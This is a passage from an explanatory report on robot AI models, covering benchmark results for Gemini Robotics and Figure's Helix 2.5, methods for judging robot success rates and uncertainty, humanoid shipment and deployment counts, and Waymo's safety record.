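Many systems therefore divide the work. In *CLIFT*, the VLA learns the task from demonstrations. It sets the joint angles of the arms and hands but gives the legs only a walking speed and direction. A separate controller, trained with RL, turns these into commands for every joint and keeps the robot balanced.

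DeepMind's launch chart gives success rates for 11 kinds of task. One set of trained weights controlled all three robot setups.

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 with Inspire hands, whole body | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2 with five-fingered SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
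| | Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo, two arms with grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | Sort varied tools into kits | 78.9% |
| | General pick and place | 74.2% |

humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* and Utomo both reproduce these figures, including the two that spread furthest, 45.7% for the floor and 92% for the bulb. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* also gives the 92%, which it credits to Bloomberg.

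The floor is the hardest of the three places to pick something up from, probably because the robot has to crouch, balance and reach at the same time. The five hand tasks average 49%, or 38% without the bulb-unscrewing task. Utomo attributes the difference between the two bulb tasks to alignment, because a hand can unscrew a bulb with a loose twist but must hold it straight to screw it in. This explanation fits the earlier results with pegs and holes, but nobody has tested it here.

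Utomo also concludes that the hand's extra joints led to worse results than a simple gripper. The chart can't support that, because it shows no task done with both. A gripper might do even worse at tying a trash bag. All five hand figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 trials per task, so small differences between them mean little.

### The planning model

The planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is a version of the general model Gemini 3.5 Flash with additional training on physical reasoning, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). Hansen and Xu's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) describes how a developer registers the VLA and any navigation software as tools for the planner. The planner watches live video, calls a tool for the next step, and checks whether the step worked before moving on or trying again. Tasks can last several minutes and involve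 hundreds of decisions.

Hansen and Xu tested that check by having models assign video frames to one of five levels of progress, from 0–20% to 80–100%. ER 2 chose the right level 57.4% of the time, compared with 46.2% for the best general-purpose model tested and 20% for random guessing. The test counts near misses as errors, so it may understate the planner's usefulness, but a robot that can't reliably tell 70% done from 90% done will sometimes stop early. ER 2 was better at finding the moment of a particular event, such as when to stop pouring, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds, though an extra second of pouring can still overfill a cup.

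DeepMind also tested the planner with three ways of controlling the robot. It completed 74.0% of tasks when a person operated the robot by remote control, 60.0% when the VLA controlled a real robot, and 42.9% when the VLA controlled a simulated one. The previous planner completed 63.6%, 48.6% and 37.4%. A person can compensate for a vague instruction or a bad grasp, so the 14-point gap between the human operator and the VLA on a real robot is a rough estimate of what better motor control would add. The 26% of tasks that failed even with a human operator probably failed because of planning mistakes.

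The planner is also meant to stop the robot when someone comes close. It scored 93.0% on a test of detecting people within a metre, up from 51.1% for its predecessor, and 97.9% on following safety instructions, up from 47.2%. Google's terms still forbid its use in safety-critical work.

### Adapting to a new robot with under 200 examples

The third model, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, is a smaller VLA that runs on the robot without an internet connection. Parada reports that it can adapt to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. This would help a laboratory with an unusual robot, which might otherwise need thousands of recordings.

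"Adapt" doesn't mean "master", however. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) charts success against the hours of data per task on two robots that the model had not met in its main training:

| Robot | On-Device 1, least to most data | On-Device 2, least to most data |
|---|---|---|
| SO101, a low-cost arm | 0% to 6.7% | 6.7% to 53.3% |
| Dexmate | 13.3% to 33.3% | 24.4% to 75.6% |

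This is a large improvement in sample efficiency over the first version. But even with the most data, the SO101 failed in nearly half its attempts. According to the same document, the model is limited on tasks unlike its training tasks and on robots with many joints, and DeepMind tested it mainly on standing two-armed robots. The figure of 200 examples therefore doesn't apply to a walking humanoid, even though both announcements came on the same day.

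### Gemini Robotics 2.5 and a car factory

DeepMind released the next VLA less than four months later. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presented it on November 10 as the company's most capable. Tests on more than 200 tasks showed success rates 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%*. These are relative gains, so a rise from 40% to 80% counts as 100%. The site also lists individual tasks:

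| Task | Baseline | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging cup and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Brush rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

The baseline scored 0% with the dustpan, but Gemini Robotics 2 had scored 32% on a dustpan task in July. Either the baseline is a different model or the task has changed, for instance to another robot or a stricter definition of success. If the two tasks are comparable, the score rose from 32% to 52% in four months, which is still fast.

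Part of the improvement came from simulation. Gemini 4 Argon built copies of real scenes and generated thousands of variations for practice, which developers combined with real demonstrations. It also analyzed videos of failed attempts and proposed causes, and the team tested the fixes in simulation and on robots.

DeepMind also tried the model on a Mercedes-Benz production line, where Apollo 2 robots picked specified parts out of full bins and placed them in the right trays. They succeeded 96% of the time. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that the planner tracked the workflow while the VLA controlled only the hands and arms, so the trial did not test whole-body control. Blanco's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that this was a single trial with no public protocol.

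Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, credited the result to a few weeks of extra training for the job, and said that performance fell only slightly when the robots moved to the real line. The 96% therefore comes from a general model that engineers prepared for one task in one place, much like QT-Opt's 96% in 2018. But this time the preparation took weeks instead of months, and the robot had to find the right part, whereas QT-Opt could grasp any object.

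## How to tell what a robot test shows

A robot's success rate depends on the test as well as the policy. In autumn 2026, *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues) tested several vision-language-action models, each given 100 demonstrations per task. The best model completed 93.6% of its trials on a pair of robot arms, but no model completed any task on a humanoid.

Anyone shown a robot video or a success rate can ask these questions in order:

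1. Was the robot autonomous? A person may be steering it by remote control, taking over when it gets stuck, or handing it things. A strict test counts such help as a failure.
2. At what speed does the video run? At four times normal speed, a five-minute job takes 75 seconds on screen. Simulators can hide time too. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, describe a simulated robot controlled by the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra. The simulation paused whenever the model was computing, and a typical attempt took about 17 times as long as it would have in real time.
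3. How many attempts did the robot make? If it succeeds 20% of the time, ten attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one success to film.
4. Who chose the objects and rooms? In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, one model opened a drawer in 25 of 25 trials but never put a marker in its holder. Another never opened the drawer but managed the marker in 22 of 25. A developer who could pick the task could make either model look perfect or nearly so.
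5. What counted as success? One model almost closed a laptop in 24 of 25 trials but closed it fully in only seven. It scored 80% for progress and 28% for success.
6. Who reset the scene? A person who puts the objects back may favour positions the robot handles well, even without meaning to. The work of resetting also doesn't appear in the success rate.
7. Were the test places absent from training? Figure trained earlier versions of its Helix model on data from the places where the robots would work, as Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, points out. Success there is weak evidence about other buildings.

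### What nine successes in ten trials mean

Suppose a robot passes all these checks and succeeds in nine trials out of ten. Over a very long series of similar trials, its success rate might still be well below 90%. The simplest formula for the uncertainty gives a range of 71% to 109%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval works better for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%:

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

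Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. With p = 0.9 and n = 10, the middle of the interval is 1.092/1.384 = 0.789 and the distance to either end is 0.267/1.384 = 0.193, so the interval runs from about 60% to 98%.

The interval narrows slowly as trials are added. With 90 successes in 100 trials, it is 83% to 94%, and with 900 in 1,000, it is 88% to 92%. Perfect scores are uncertain too, since ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%. No successes in 25 trials are compatible with a rate as high as 13%.

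Small samples are even less useful for comparing robots. One robot might succeed in nine of ten trials and another in six of ten. If both were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear about 30% of the time.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and typical of the intended use, and the interval can't correct for trials that aren't. Ten attempts to lift the same mug from the same spot, for example, are evidence of how well the robot lifts that mug from that spot.

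### Why long tasks fail

A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of finishing a task with 100 independent steps. To finish 90% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

Steps are independent if the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. In household chores they often aren't, so the true completion rate can be higher or lower than 37%. A badly folded towel may be harder to fold the second time, which lowers the rate, while recovering from mistakes raises it. If the robot notices every mistake and gets one more try with the same odds, only one step in 10,000 fails for good, and it finishes the whole task 99% of the time.

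Differences between homes matter too, because an average can be a poor guide to how the robot will do in a hard home. Suppose it gets every step right in half the homes and 98% of steps right in the other half. It still averages 99% per step, but it finishes 57% of tasks overall, with 100% finished in the easy homes and only 13% in the hard ones.

The same calculation helps in judging a video. In January 2026, Figure showed a humanoid running its Helix 02 model unloading and reloading a dishwasher in 61 actions over four minutes, without human intervention. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* calls this the longest and most complex task a humanoid had completed autonomously, but The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the company gave no error rate or number of attempts. If each action succeeded independently 99% of the time, the robot would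 complete the sequence in 54% of attempts, while at 95% per action it would do so in about one attempt in 23. The video is compatible with either rate, so it shows that the robot can do the task but not how often it succeeds.

### Applying the questions to Helix 2.5

On September 17, 2026, Figure published much better evidence for its next model, Helix 2.5. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a detailed Korean account of Figure's report, gives the counts. Index is Figure's collection of data on human behaviour.

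| Task | Requirement for success | With Index | Without Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold towels | All four folded and in the basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidy toys | All 13 to 15 in the basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Make a bed | Pillows and duvet corners at the head, duvet flat | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Total | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's text gives the total without Index as 9%, but 35 of 420 is 8.3%.

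If a person had to step in for safety, Figure stopped the trial and counted it as a failure. But 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a person handing the robot the basket for the toys in the published video. If staff also did this in the scored trials, the robot didn't do quite the whole chore by itself.

In that video, tidying a room took about a minute and a half, and folding four towels took more than five minutes. The time limits were generous, at one minute per toy and three minutes per towel.

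Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), also posted four hours of video from the homes. If towel folding usually took five minutes, the 140 towel trials alone would last nearly 12 hours. So unless the video is sped up, it must show only a selection of the trials, which makes the table better evidence of reliability.

Figure chose the test locations, renting 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. A reporter for the Chinese technology site 极客公园 thought they still looked like well-lit show homes. The robots used the sofas, beds and folding surfaces that were already there, but the company supplied the toys, towels and bedding. An AI model and then human reviewers checked that these objects didn't appear in the data for the three tasks.

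Before each trial, people scattered the toys, dropped the towels without arranging them, and messed up the bed. They followed the same rules for the policies with and without Index. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次「空手」进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the evaluation was blind, which normally means the scorers didn't know which policy they were watching.

Figure collected no training data in the 30 homes, but it had trained a separate policy for each of the three chores, using demonstrations recorded elsewhere. The company calls the result "zero-shot" to mean that the homes and objects were new to the robots. The result doesn't show that the robot could do a fourth chore on request.

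The 95% Wilson interval for 237 successes in 420 trials is 52% to 61%. This is somewhat too narrow, because the trials took place in only 30 homes and one awkward bedroom can cause several failures. When each home has the same number of trials, the usual correction divides the total number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials per home and r is the correlation between results in the same home. With m = 14 and an assumed r of 0.1, the 420 trials give about as much information as 183 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 49% and 63%.

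The gap between 8% and 56% is far too large to be chance. The policy without Index started from random weights, so the gap shows that Index is much better than no earlier training. The test doesn't show whether Index is better than the usual starting point, a network already trained on images and text, which Helix 02 had used.

Two people in the industry drew harsher conclusions, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). Tony Zhao, who helped build the ALOHA robot and now runs the rival company Sunday Robotics, pointed out that the robot failed nearly half the time and argued that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. Nikolai Ensslen, who is also developing humanoid systems, argued that the results prove imitation learning can't generalise.

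Zhao's objection is fair, especially for a robot working near children and breakable objects. Ensslen's objection holds only if generalising means working every time in every new place. In the ordinary sense of the word, a policy that makes two-thirds of the beds in unfamiliar homes has generalised to some extent.

Figure's totals don't show how much the results varied between homes, how many failures were safety stops, or how the company selected the homes. Its executives emphasise that the robot succeeded at least once in every home, but that is easy to achieve with an average of 14 trials per home. A robot with only a 10% chance of success on each trial would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 trials.

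### Simulators, company trials and shared tests

A simulator can give every competitor the same starting scenes and check success automatically. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a simulated two-armed robot on wheels does household chores. The 2025 competition had 50 tasks, which took 6.6 minutes on average, according to *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), which describes the winning entry. The 2026 competition has 100 tasks.

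The main measure is the Q-score, the fraction of a task's goal conditions that an attempt meets. A robot that meets three of four conditions scores 0.75 but hasn't completed the task. The average Q-score is therefore usually higher than the success rate. Larchenko and colleagues came ninth in 2026 with a Q-score of 0.446 but completed the task in 27.3% of attempts.

Stronger systems still fail most of the time. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that a system called A²-MEAS reached a Q-score of 0.619 and completed 41.4% of 500 attempts on the first 50 tasks. Averages also hide large differences between tasks. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) reports that the entry that came second overall made microwave popcorn in 90% to 100% of attempts over three validation rounds but chopped wood in at most 10%.

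Simulated tests are cheap enough that Larchenko and colleagues could run 1,000 attempts in about 20 hours for some $300. The organisers retested only the top entries on private test scenes, so the team's overall score comes from its own run of the official software on public ones. Even a score from the private scenes wouldn't show how much performance the policy would lose on a real robot.

A company can test its robot in realistic places, as Figure did, but it has an interest in the result, and rivals rarely run the same test. Sunday Robotics reports that its robot folded clothing successfully in 778 of 785 attempts, or 99.1%, compared with Figure's 62% for towels. But each of Sunday's attempts involved one garment, while each of Figure's involved four towels. If the outcome for each towel were independent, Figure's robot would have succeeded with about 89% of towels, since 0.89⁴ is roughly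 0.62. Differences in the robots, fabrics, rooms or rules for a good fold could explain the remaining gap.

Shared tests on real robots run different developers' policies under the same conditions. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) is a large evaluation of this kind. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) describes a network of evaluators at seven academic institutions. The evaluators chose their own tasks and ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which. More than 600 such comparisons ranked seven policies more accurately than conventional tests at a single site.

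*RoboColosseum* extends this approach to four types of robot. Between September 17 and October 28, 2026, paid operators made 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories. A task might be easy or nearly impossible, so simply counting successes would favour a policy that happened to get easy ones. Nguyen and colleagues therefore estimate the ability of each policy, θ, together with the difficulty of each task, β:

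P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

If a policy's ability equals a task's difficulty, the policy should succeed half the time. If its ability exceeds the difficulty by 2, it should succeed 88% of the time. If two policies both fail a task, the task is probably hard, and if both succeed, it is probably easy. A simple count of wins would treat both cases as ties.

The highest-rated systems on the three types of arm were general-purpose models, not specialised robot policies. GPT-6 Astra led on the Franka arm, and Claude Opus 5.5 led on the other two, a low-cost arm called the SO-101 and a pair of arms. But a high rating didn't mean a system was reliable. In six categories of task, no system completed more than 13% of its attempts. Across all systems, the success rate fell from 30.7% on the tasks people had rated easiest to 0.4% on those rated hardest.

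In a separate part of the study, the team trained the robot policies on 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded at the test site with the same robot. These policies succeeded far more often on the arms. The table compares these results with other leading or prominent results from 2026.

| Test | Place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR, first 50 tasks | Simulator | A²-MEAS: 41.4% |
| Figure's own trials | 30 unfamiliar homes | Helix 2.5: 56% |
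| *RoboColosseum*, no task-specific training | 124 varied sites | At most 13% in any category |
| *RoboColosseum*, trained for each task | Pair of arms | π0.5: 93.6% |
| | Franka arm | π0.5: 84.0% |
| | SO-101 arm | GR00T N1.7: 82.4% |
| | Unitree G1 humanoid | All policies: 0% |

The tasks differ, so these percentages can't be used to rank the systems. They do show why a 90% success rate on trained tasks is compatible with a rate of about 10% on whatever an evaluator requests. The best policy also depends on the robot. Nguyen and colleagues measured how closely policy rankings agreed across robots and got 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means every robot produces the same ranking.

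### Why robots have no equivalent of the Atari score

A researcher can still run DQN on the same Space Invaders program that DeepMind used, and the program will count the points the same way. Nobody can repeat Figure's September trials as exactly, because the light, the furniture and the folds in the towels will have changed, and the robot's motors and fingers will have worn. Even a second robot of the same design can give different results, as Keen Technologies found with its Atari-playing robots.

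Ratings don't have a fixed scale either. In the formula Nguyen and colleagues use, adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted success rates unchanged. A rating is therefore meaningful only relative to the policies and tasks in the same analysis. To compare ratings from 2026 and 2028, researchers would need to include some of the same policies or tasks in both analyses.

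*RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with 18 real-world tasks on three types of robot, may have the closest equivalent to Atari's human baseline. It compares policies with expert operators who each have more than 1,500 hours of experience steering robots. The operators use the same robots under the same task rules, so the comparison separates weak control from weak hardware. If an operator succeeds in 80% of trials and a policy in 60%, the policy reaches 75% of the human level on that robot, though a person working with bare hands would set a much higher standard.

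A repeatable test would need a robot and a set of objects that other laboratories can buy, and photographs showing how to place the objects. It would also need written time limits and success criteria, blind scoring by people outside the company, and a record of every attempt and intervention. Some tasks would have to stay secret so that developers couldn't train for them.

The organisers should also keep one old policy unchanged and test it again each year. If its success rate rises from 40% to 50%, the test has probably become easier, and newer policies' measured gains should be reduced to account for that. Testing takes labour, and *RoboColosseum* employs up to 30 full-time operators. Its organisers reduce the work by choosing the pairs of policies whose ranking is least certain. They needed 400 to 500 comparisons to reach about 90% agreement with the full ranking, compared with roughly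 1,000 when they chose pairs evenly.

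## How to count robots that do real work

A company may announce a thousand robots when it has only signed a conditional plan for them, delivered three and earned almost nothing from those. News reports often use "deployments" for both planned and delivered robots, so anyone counting working robots has to find out which ones a figure includes.

### From plan to payback

| Stage | What has happened | Document that can prove it |
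|---|---|---|
| Planned | A company intends to build or use the robots | Press release |
| Ordered | A customer has signed a contract | Company filing that gives the conditions |
| Shipped | The maker has sent the robots out | Company filing, or a research firm's count |
| Installed | The robots stand ready at the customer's site | Customer statement |
| Working | They do the customer's work on ordinary days | Customer's record of hours and output |
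| Working without human help | They finish the work without a person steering or rescuing them | Log of interventions, or regulator's data |
| Worth their cost | They save or earn more than they cost | Customer's accounts |

A press release is good evidence of a plan but weak evidence of anything further down the table. False statements in a stock-market filing can bring legal penalties, so filings often include conditions that the press release leaves out. But filings cover contracts and money, and rarely show how many hours a robot ran. The customer knows the hours, and usually has less reason than the maker to exaggerate, unless it also owns shares in the maker.

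In November 2026 GXO, a company that runs warehouses for other firms, announced a plan with Apptronik for up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids over four years. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that trials begin in 2027 and that, if they meet agreed targets for safety and productivity, the first deployment would follow late that year. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) describes the agreement as a letter of intent, so these robots count as planned rather than ordered. Apollo's 96% success rate on the Mercedes-Benz line came from a trial, so that work doesn't count as deployment either.

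### How many humanoids makers shipped in 2026

The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoid shipments in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the year so far, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Its count for the first half was just over 22,000 (Counterpoint Research, 2026). Other organisations got different totals for the same six months. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists three of the counts, and *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives a fourth.

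| Who counted | First half of 2026 | Reported growth in a year | Implied first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 272% | About 5,100 |
| Counterpoint | Over 22,000 | Nearly 300% | About 5,500 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | 432% | About 4,700 |
| A Chinese industry alliance, Chinese makers only | Over 30,000 | Not given | – |

The highest count is 57% above the lowest, even though it covers only Chinese makers. Part of the difference may come from how each firm defines a humanoid. Counterpoint's note, for instance, discusses a Galbot model that has two arms but rolls on wheels. The three research firms agree that shipments rose about four- or fivefold in a year, so the growth is much more certain than the total.

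A company's own accounts offer a partial check on research firms' estimates. The Chinese maker UBTech reported selling 921 full-size humanoids in the first half, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026). Counterpoint's estimate was close, at 4.4% of the market, or roughly 970 robots. The check is weaker for AgiBot, the largest maker, because it cited Counterpoint when it put its shipments at 9,700, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Research firms often rely on numbers from the makers, so the figure may have come from AgiBot.

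A shipment count also doesn't show how many robots have been installed, even when it is labeled "installations". Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* used that label for the 2025 total. In August 2026 the firm forecast more than 50,000 shipments for the year, which it described as growth of 210%. That implies about 16,000 shipments in 2025 (50,000 ÷ 3.1), so Counterpoint had apparently used both words for the same robots.

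### What the shipped robots do

According to Counterpoint, more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Another 19% went to service and guidance, such as greeting customers in shops. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%, or about 4,000 robots combined.

Other analysts describe the market differently. Smart Analytics Global put industrial and commercial uses at more than 70% of shipments in the same period, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. Helen Fang of HSBC estimates that factories account for about half of Chinese demand. In April, IDC (2026) had put more than 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

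The categories explain some of this. If a shopping centre rents a robot to dance, one analyst can call that entertainment and another commercial use. But different labels can't explain the gap between Fang's 50% for factories and Counterpoint's 13% for manufacturing, unless the two define factory demand very differently. For example, a robot that a carmaker buys to record training data might count as either factory demand or research.

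An industry's share of the humanoid market also depends on whether analysts count robots or revenue. Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* put manufacturing and warehousing at 23% of humanoid sales revenue in 2025, a larger share than their share of robots shipped. Factory models tend to be bigger and more expensive. UBTech's 921 robots brought in about 640,000 yuan each, including services, while Unitree's humanoids sold for an average of about 166,000 yuan in 2025.

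The most useful estimate of how many robots are at work comes from Alex Zhou, founder of LinkerBot, a Chinese company that makes robot hands. According to Nexithon Technologies, Zhou told Bloomberg in October 2026 that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025, but that the number actually working was in the low thousands. Customers had bought most of the others for entertainment.

This is one executive's estimate, but the makers' own statements are consistent with it. An AgiBot executive said that more than 1,000 of the more than 20,000 robots the company had sold, or about 5%, were working in Chinese factories. Galbot reports more than 1,200 deployed robots, including some in about 200 shops. Even if both companies are right, the total is only a little over 2,000 robots.

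Zhou's estimate excludes robots that entertain, which is debatable. A robot that performs daily at a theme park does work for its owner, so it counts as deployed under the definition used here, but it isn't evidence that humanoids can do a warehouse worker's job. The distinction matters more now than in early 2026 because parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year.

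### Agility's record at each stage

Agility Robotics, an American company, makes Digit, a two-legged robot that carries plastic boxes called totes. The company had to publish its accounts to list on the Nasdaq stock exchange, which it did on November 5, 2026. Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*, analyses the filing from an investor's point of view, and Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, gives its main figures. With these accounts and statements by customers, we can follow one product through the stages.

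| Stage | Agility's record | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | About 800 Digit 5 robots in 2027 and up to 25,000 by 2035 | Agility's filing |
| Ordered | 1,000 Digit 5 robots for one customer, with conditions | Agility's filing |
| Built | About 10 Digit 5 robots | Nexithon Technologies |
| Installed | Three robots at GXO; three or eight at Schaeffler | Agility and Schaeffler |
| Working | Over 100,000 totes moved at GXO; over 65,000 hours at all sites | GXO and Agility |
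| Working without human help | No published figure | – |
| Worth their cost | No return yet at GXO | GXO's chief executive |

Agility values the order for 1,000 robots at more than $300 million. GeekWire says this figure depends on Agility reaching certain milestones and is not current revenue. Nexithon Technologies says the customer is a related party, meaning it has other ties to Agility. The customer also receives rights to buy Agility shares as the robots go into service. This gives it a reason to order that an ordinary warehouse wouldn't have, so the order is weaker evidence that the robot is worth $8,500 a month.

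Agility's count of nine sites means different things in different documents. Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI* quotes Agility's phrase "deployment commitments across nine customer facilities", while Crowe wrote that Agility had deployed Digit at nine sites. A commitment can exist before a robot arrives. Customers and makers can also disagree about the number of robots. Schaeffler, a car-parts company, stated in July 2026 that three Digits worked in its American plants, while Agility's slides listed eight.

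The best record of actual work comes from GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, where Digit robots lift totes from mobile robots and put them on conveyors. They started in mid-2024 and reached 100,000 totes in November 2025, about 510 days later. TMTPost's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026) calculates an average of 196 totes a day for the whole site and compares that with one warehouse worker's output in one shift.

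The average may understate what Digit can do, because the robots may have spent much of that time waiting for totes or repairs. Neither company has published the hours worked at the site, so it is impossible to tell slow robots from unused ones. The 65,000 hours at all sites equal about seven and a half years of one robot running non-stop, or 32 people working full time for a year.

Agility also reports about 98% accuracy at GXO "while on-task". If that means 98% of totes were handled correctly, around four a day went wrong. The figure doesn't measure how often a person had to step in or how long the robot was off task.

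Revenue is another check on how many robots are working. Agility's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $174,362, according to Nexithon Technologies, and TMTPost's *Agility上市，人形机器人开始计算“转化率”* gives the same figure to the nearest thousand. At the $8,500 a month that Agility plans to charge for Digit 5, this would pay for 20.5 robot-months, or between three and four robots for half a year. More robots could have been working, since earlier contracts may have been cheaper and customers may not pay during trials, but Agility can't have been charging the full price for more than a few.

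Agility's sales in 2025 were higher, at $1.8 million, mostly from robots it sold outright. Sankar found that $1.1 million of this came from related parties, including an investor that bought five robots. AgiBot took in almost 2 billion yuan (about $300 million) in the first half of 2026. Unitree made a profit of 387 million yuan in the first nine months. Selling humanoids is already a real business, though Unitree's customers mostly want them for research, education and entertainment.

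### Waymo's driverless cars

The work of driverless cars is far better documented than that of humanoids. Rides and miles are easy to count, and American regulators require permits and crash reports. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, gives more than half a million rides a week (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*). The cars carry no driver, although remote staff can advise a car that gets stuck. These figures show how much work the cars do, but not whether the rides cover their cost.

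The same article reports Waymo's own safety analysis, which covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The calculation compares rates:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's injury crashes ÷ Waymo's miles) / (human injury crashes ÷ human miles)

If human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes over a given distance, Waymo's cars had 18.

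The human crash rate is harder to estimate. For a 2025 study of Waymo's first 56.7 million miles, the company's researchers took human crashes from police records in the same cities, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human total to allow for unreported injury crashes. If that allowance is too large, it favours Waymo, but it can't explain the result. Even if a similar allowance had wrongly raised the human rate in the newer analysis by half, the reduction would still be 73% (1 − 0.18 × 1.5).

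The human drivers in such a comparison include drunk, tired and distracted ones, so the 82% is relative to average driving. A careful, sober driver would be harder to beat. The 270 million miles are also too few to measure deaths precisely. American traffic kills about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, or about three over that distance. If Waymo's cars had one death instead of three, chance alone could easily explain the difference.

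Waymo's injury-crash rate doesn't count dangerous behaviour that injures nobody. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 in California, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another tried to get past police who were holding back traffic. On November 11 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, so these incidents would not change the rate.

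Waymo then stopped all freeway rides, which it had offered in only five of its 13 operating areas, but continued city rides (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems. A good average over all roads can hide a serious weakness on one kind of road, much as a robot's average success rate can hide a task it always fails.

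Waymo also issued two safety recalls in November, one of them before it had a fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Recalls can't be compared directly with the 82%, because human drivers have no equivalent. They are still useful for counting, because an American recall notice has to describe the defect and estimate how many vehicles may have it, which gives outsiders a number that doesn't come from marketing. No comparable public record exists for humanoids in warehouses.

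### Why deployment can trail ability

A robot may be able to do a job and still cost too much. At $8,500 a month, Digit has to work enough hours to compete with a warehouse worker, who costs an employer about $24 to $28 an hour by Sankar's estimate. The number of hours needed is

H = 8,500 / (w × q)

where w is the hourly cost of a worker and q is the robot's speed relative to that worker. With w = $26 and equal speed, H is about 327 hours a month, or roughly two shifts a day. On a single shift, Digit costs about $49 an hour.

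If Digit works at half a person's speed, it must run for 654 of the roughly 730 hours in a month to break even. Below about 45% of a person's speed, it can't break even at that wage even if it never stops. For a warehouse that runs one shift, better reliability might therefore not make the robot worth buying, but a higher speed or lower price could. These figures leave out the $25,000 installation fee and the cost of anyone who helps the robot.

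Agility expects the cost of building each robot to fall from about $150,000 to $75,000 once it makes 1,000 a year. It has to pay to build the robots before it can collect rent on them, so even willing customers may have to wait.

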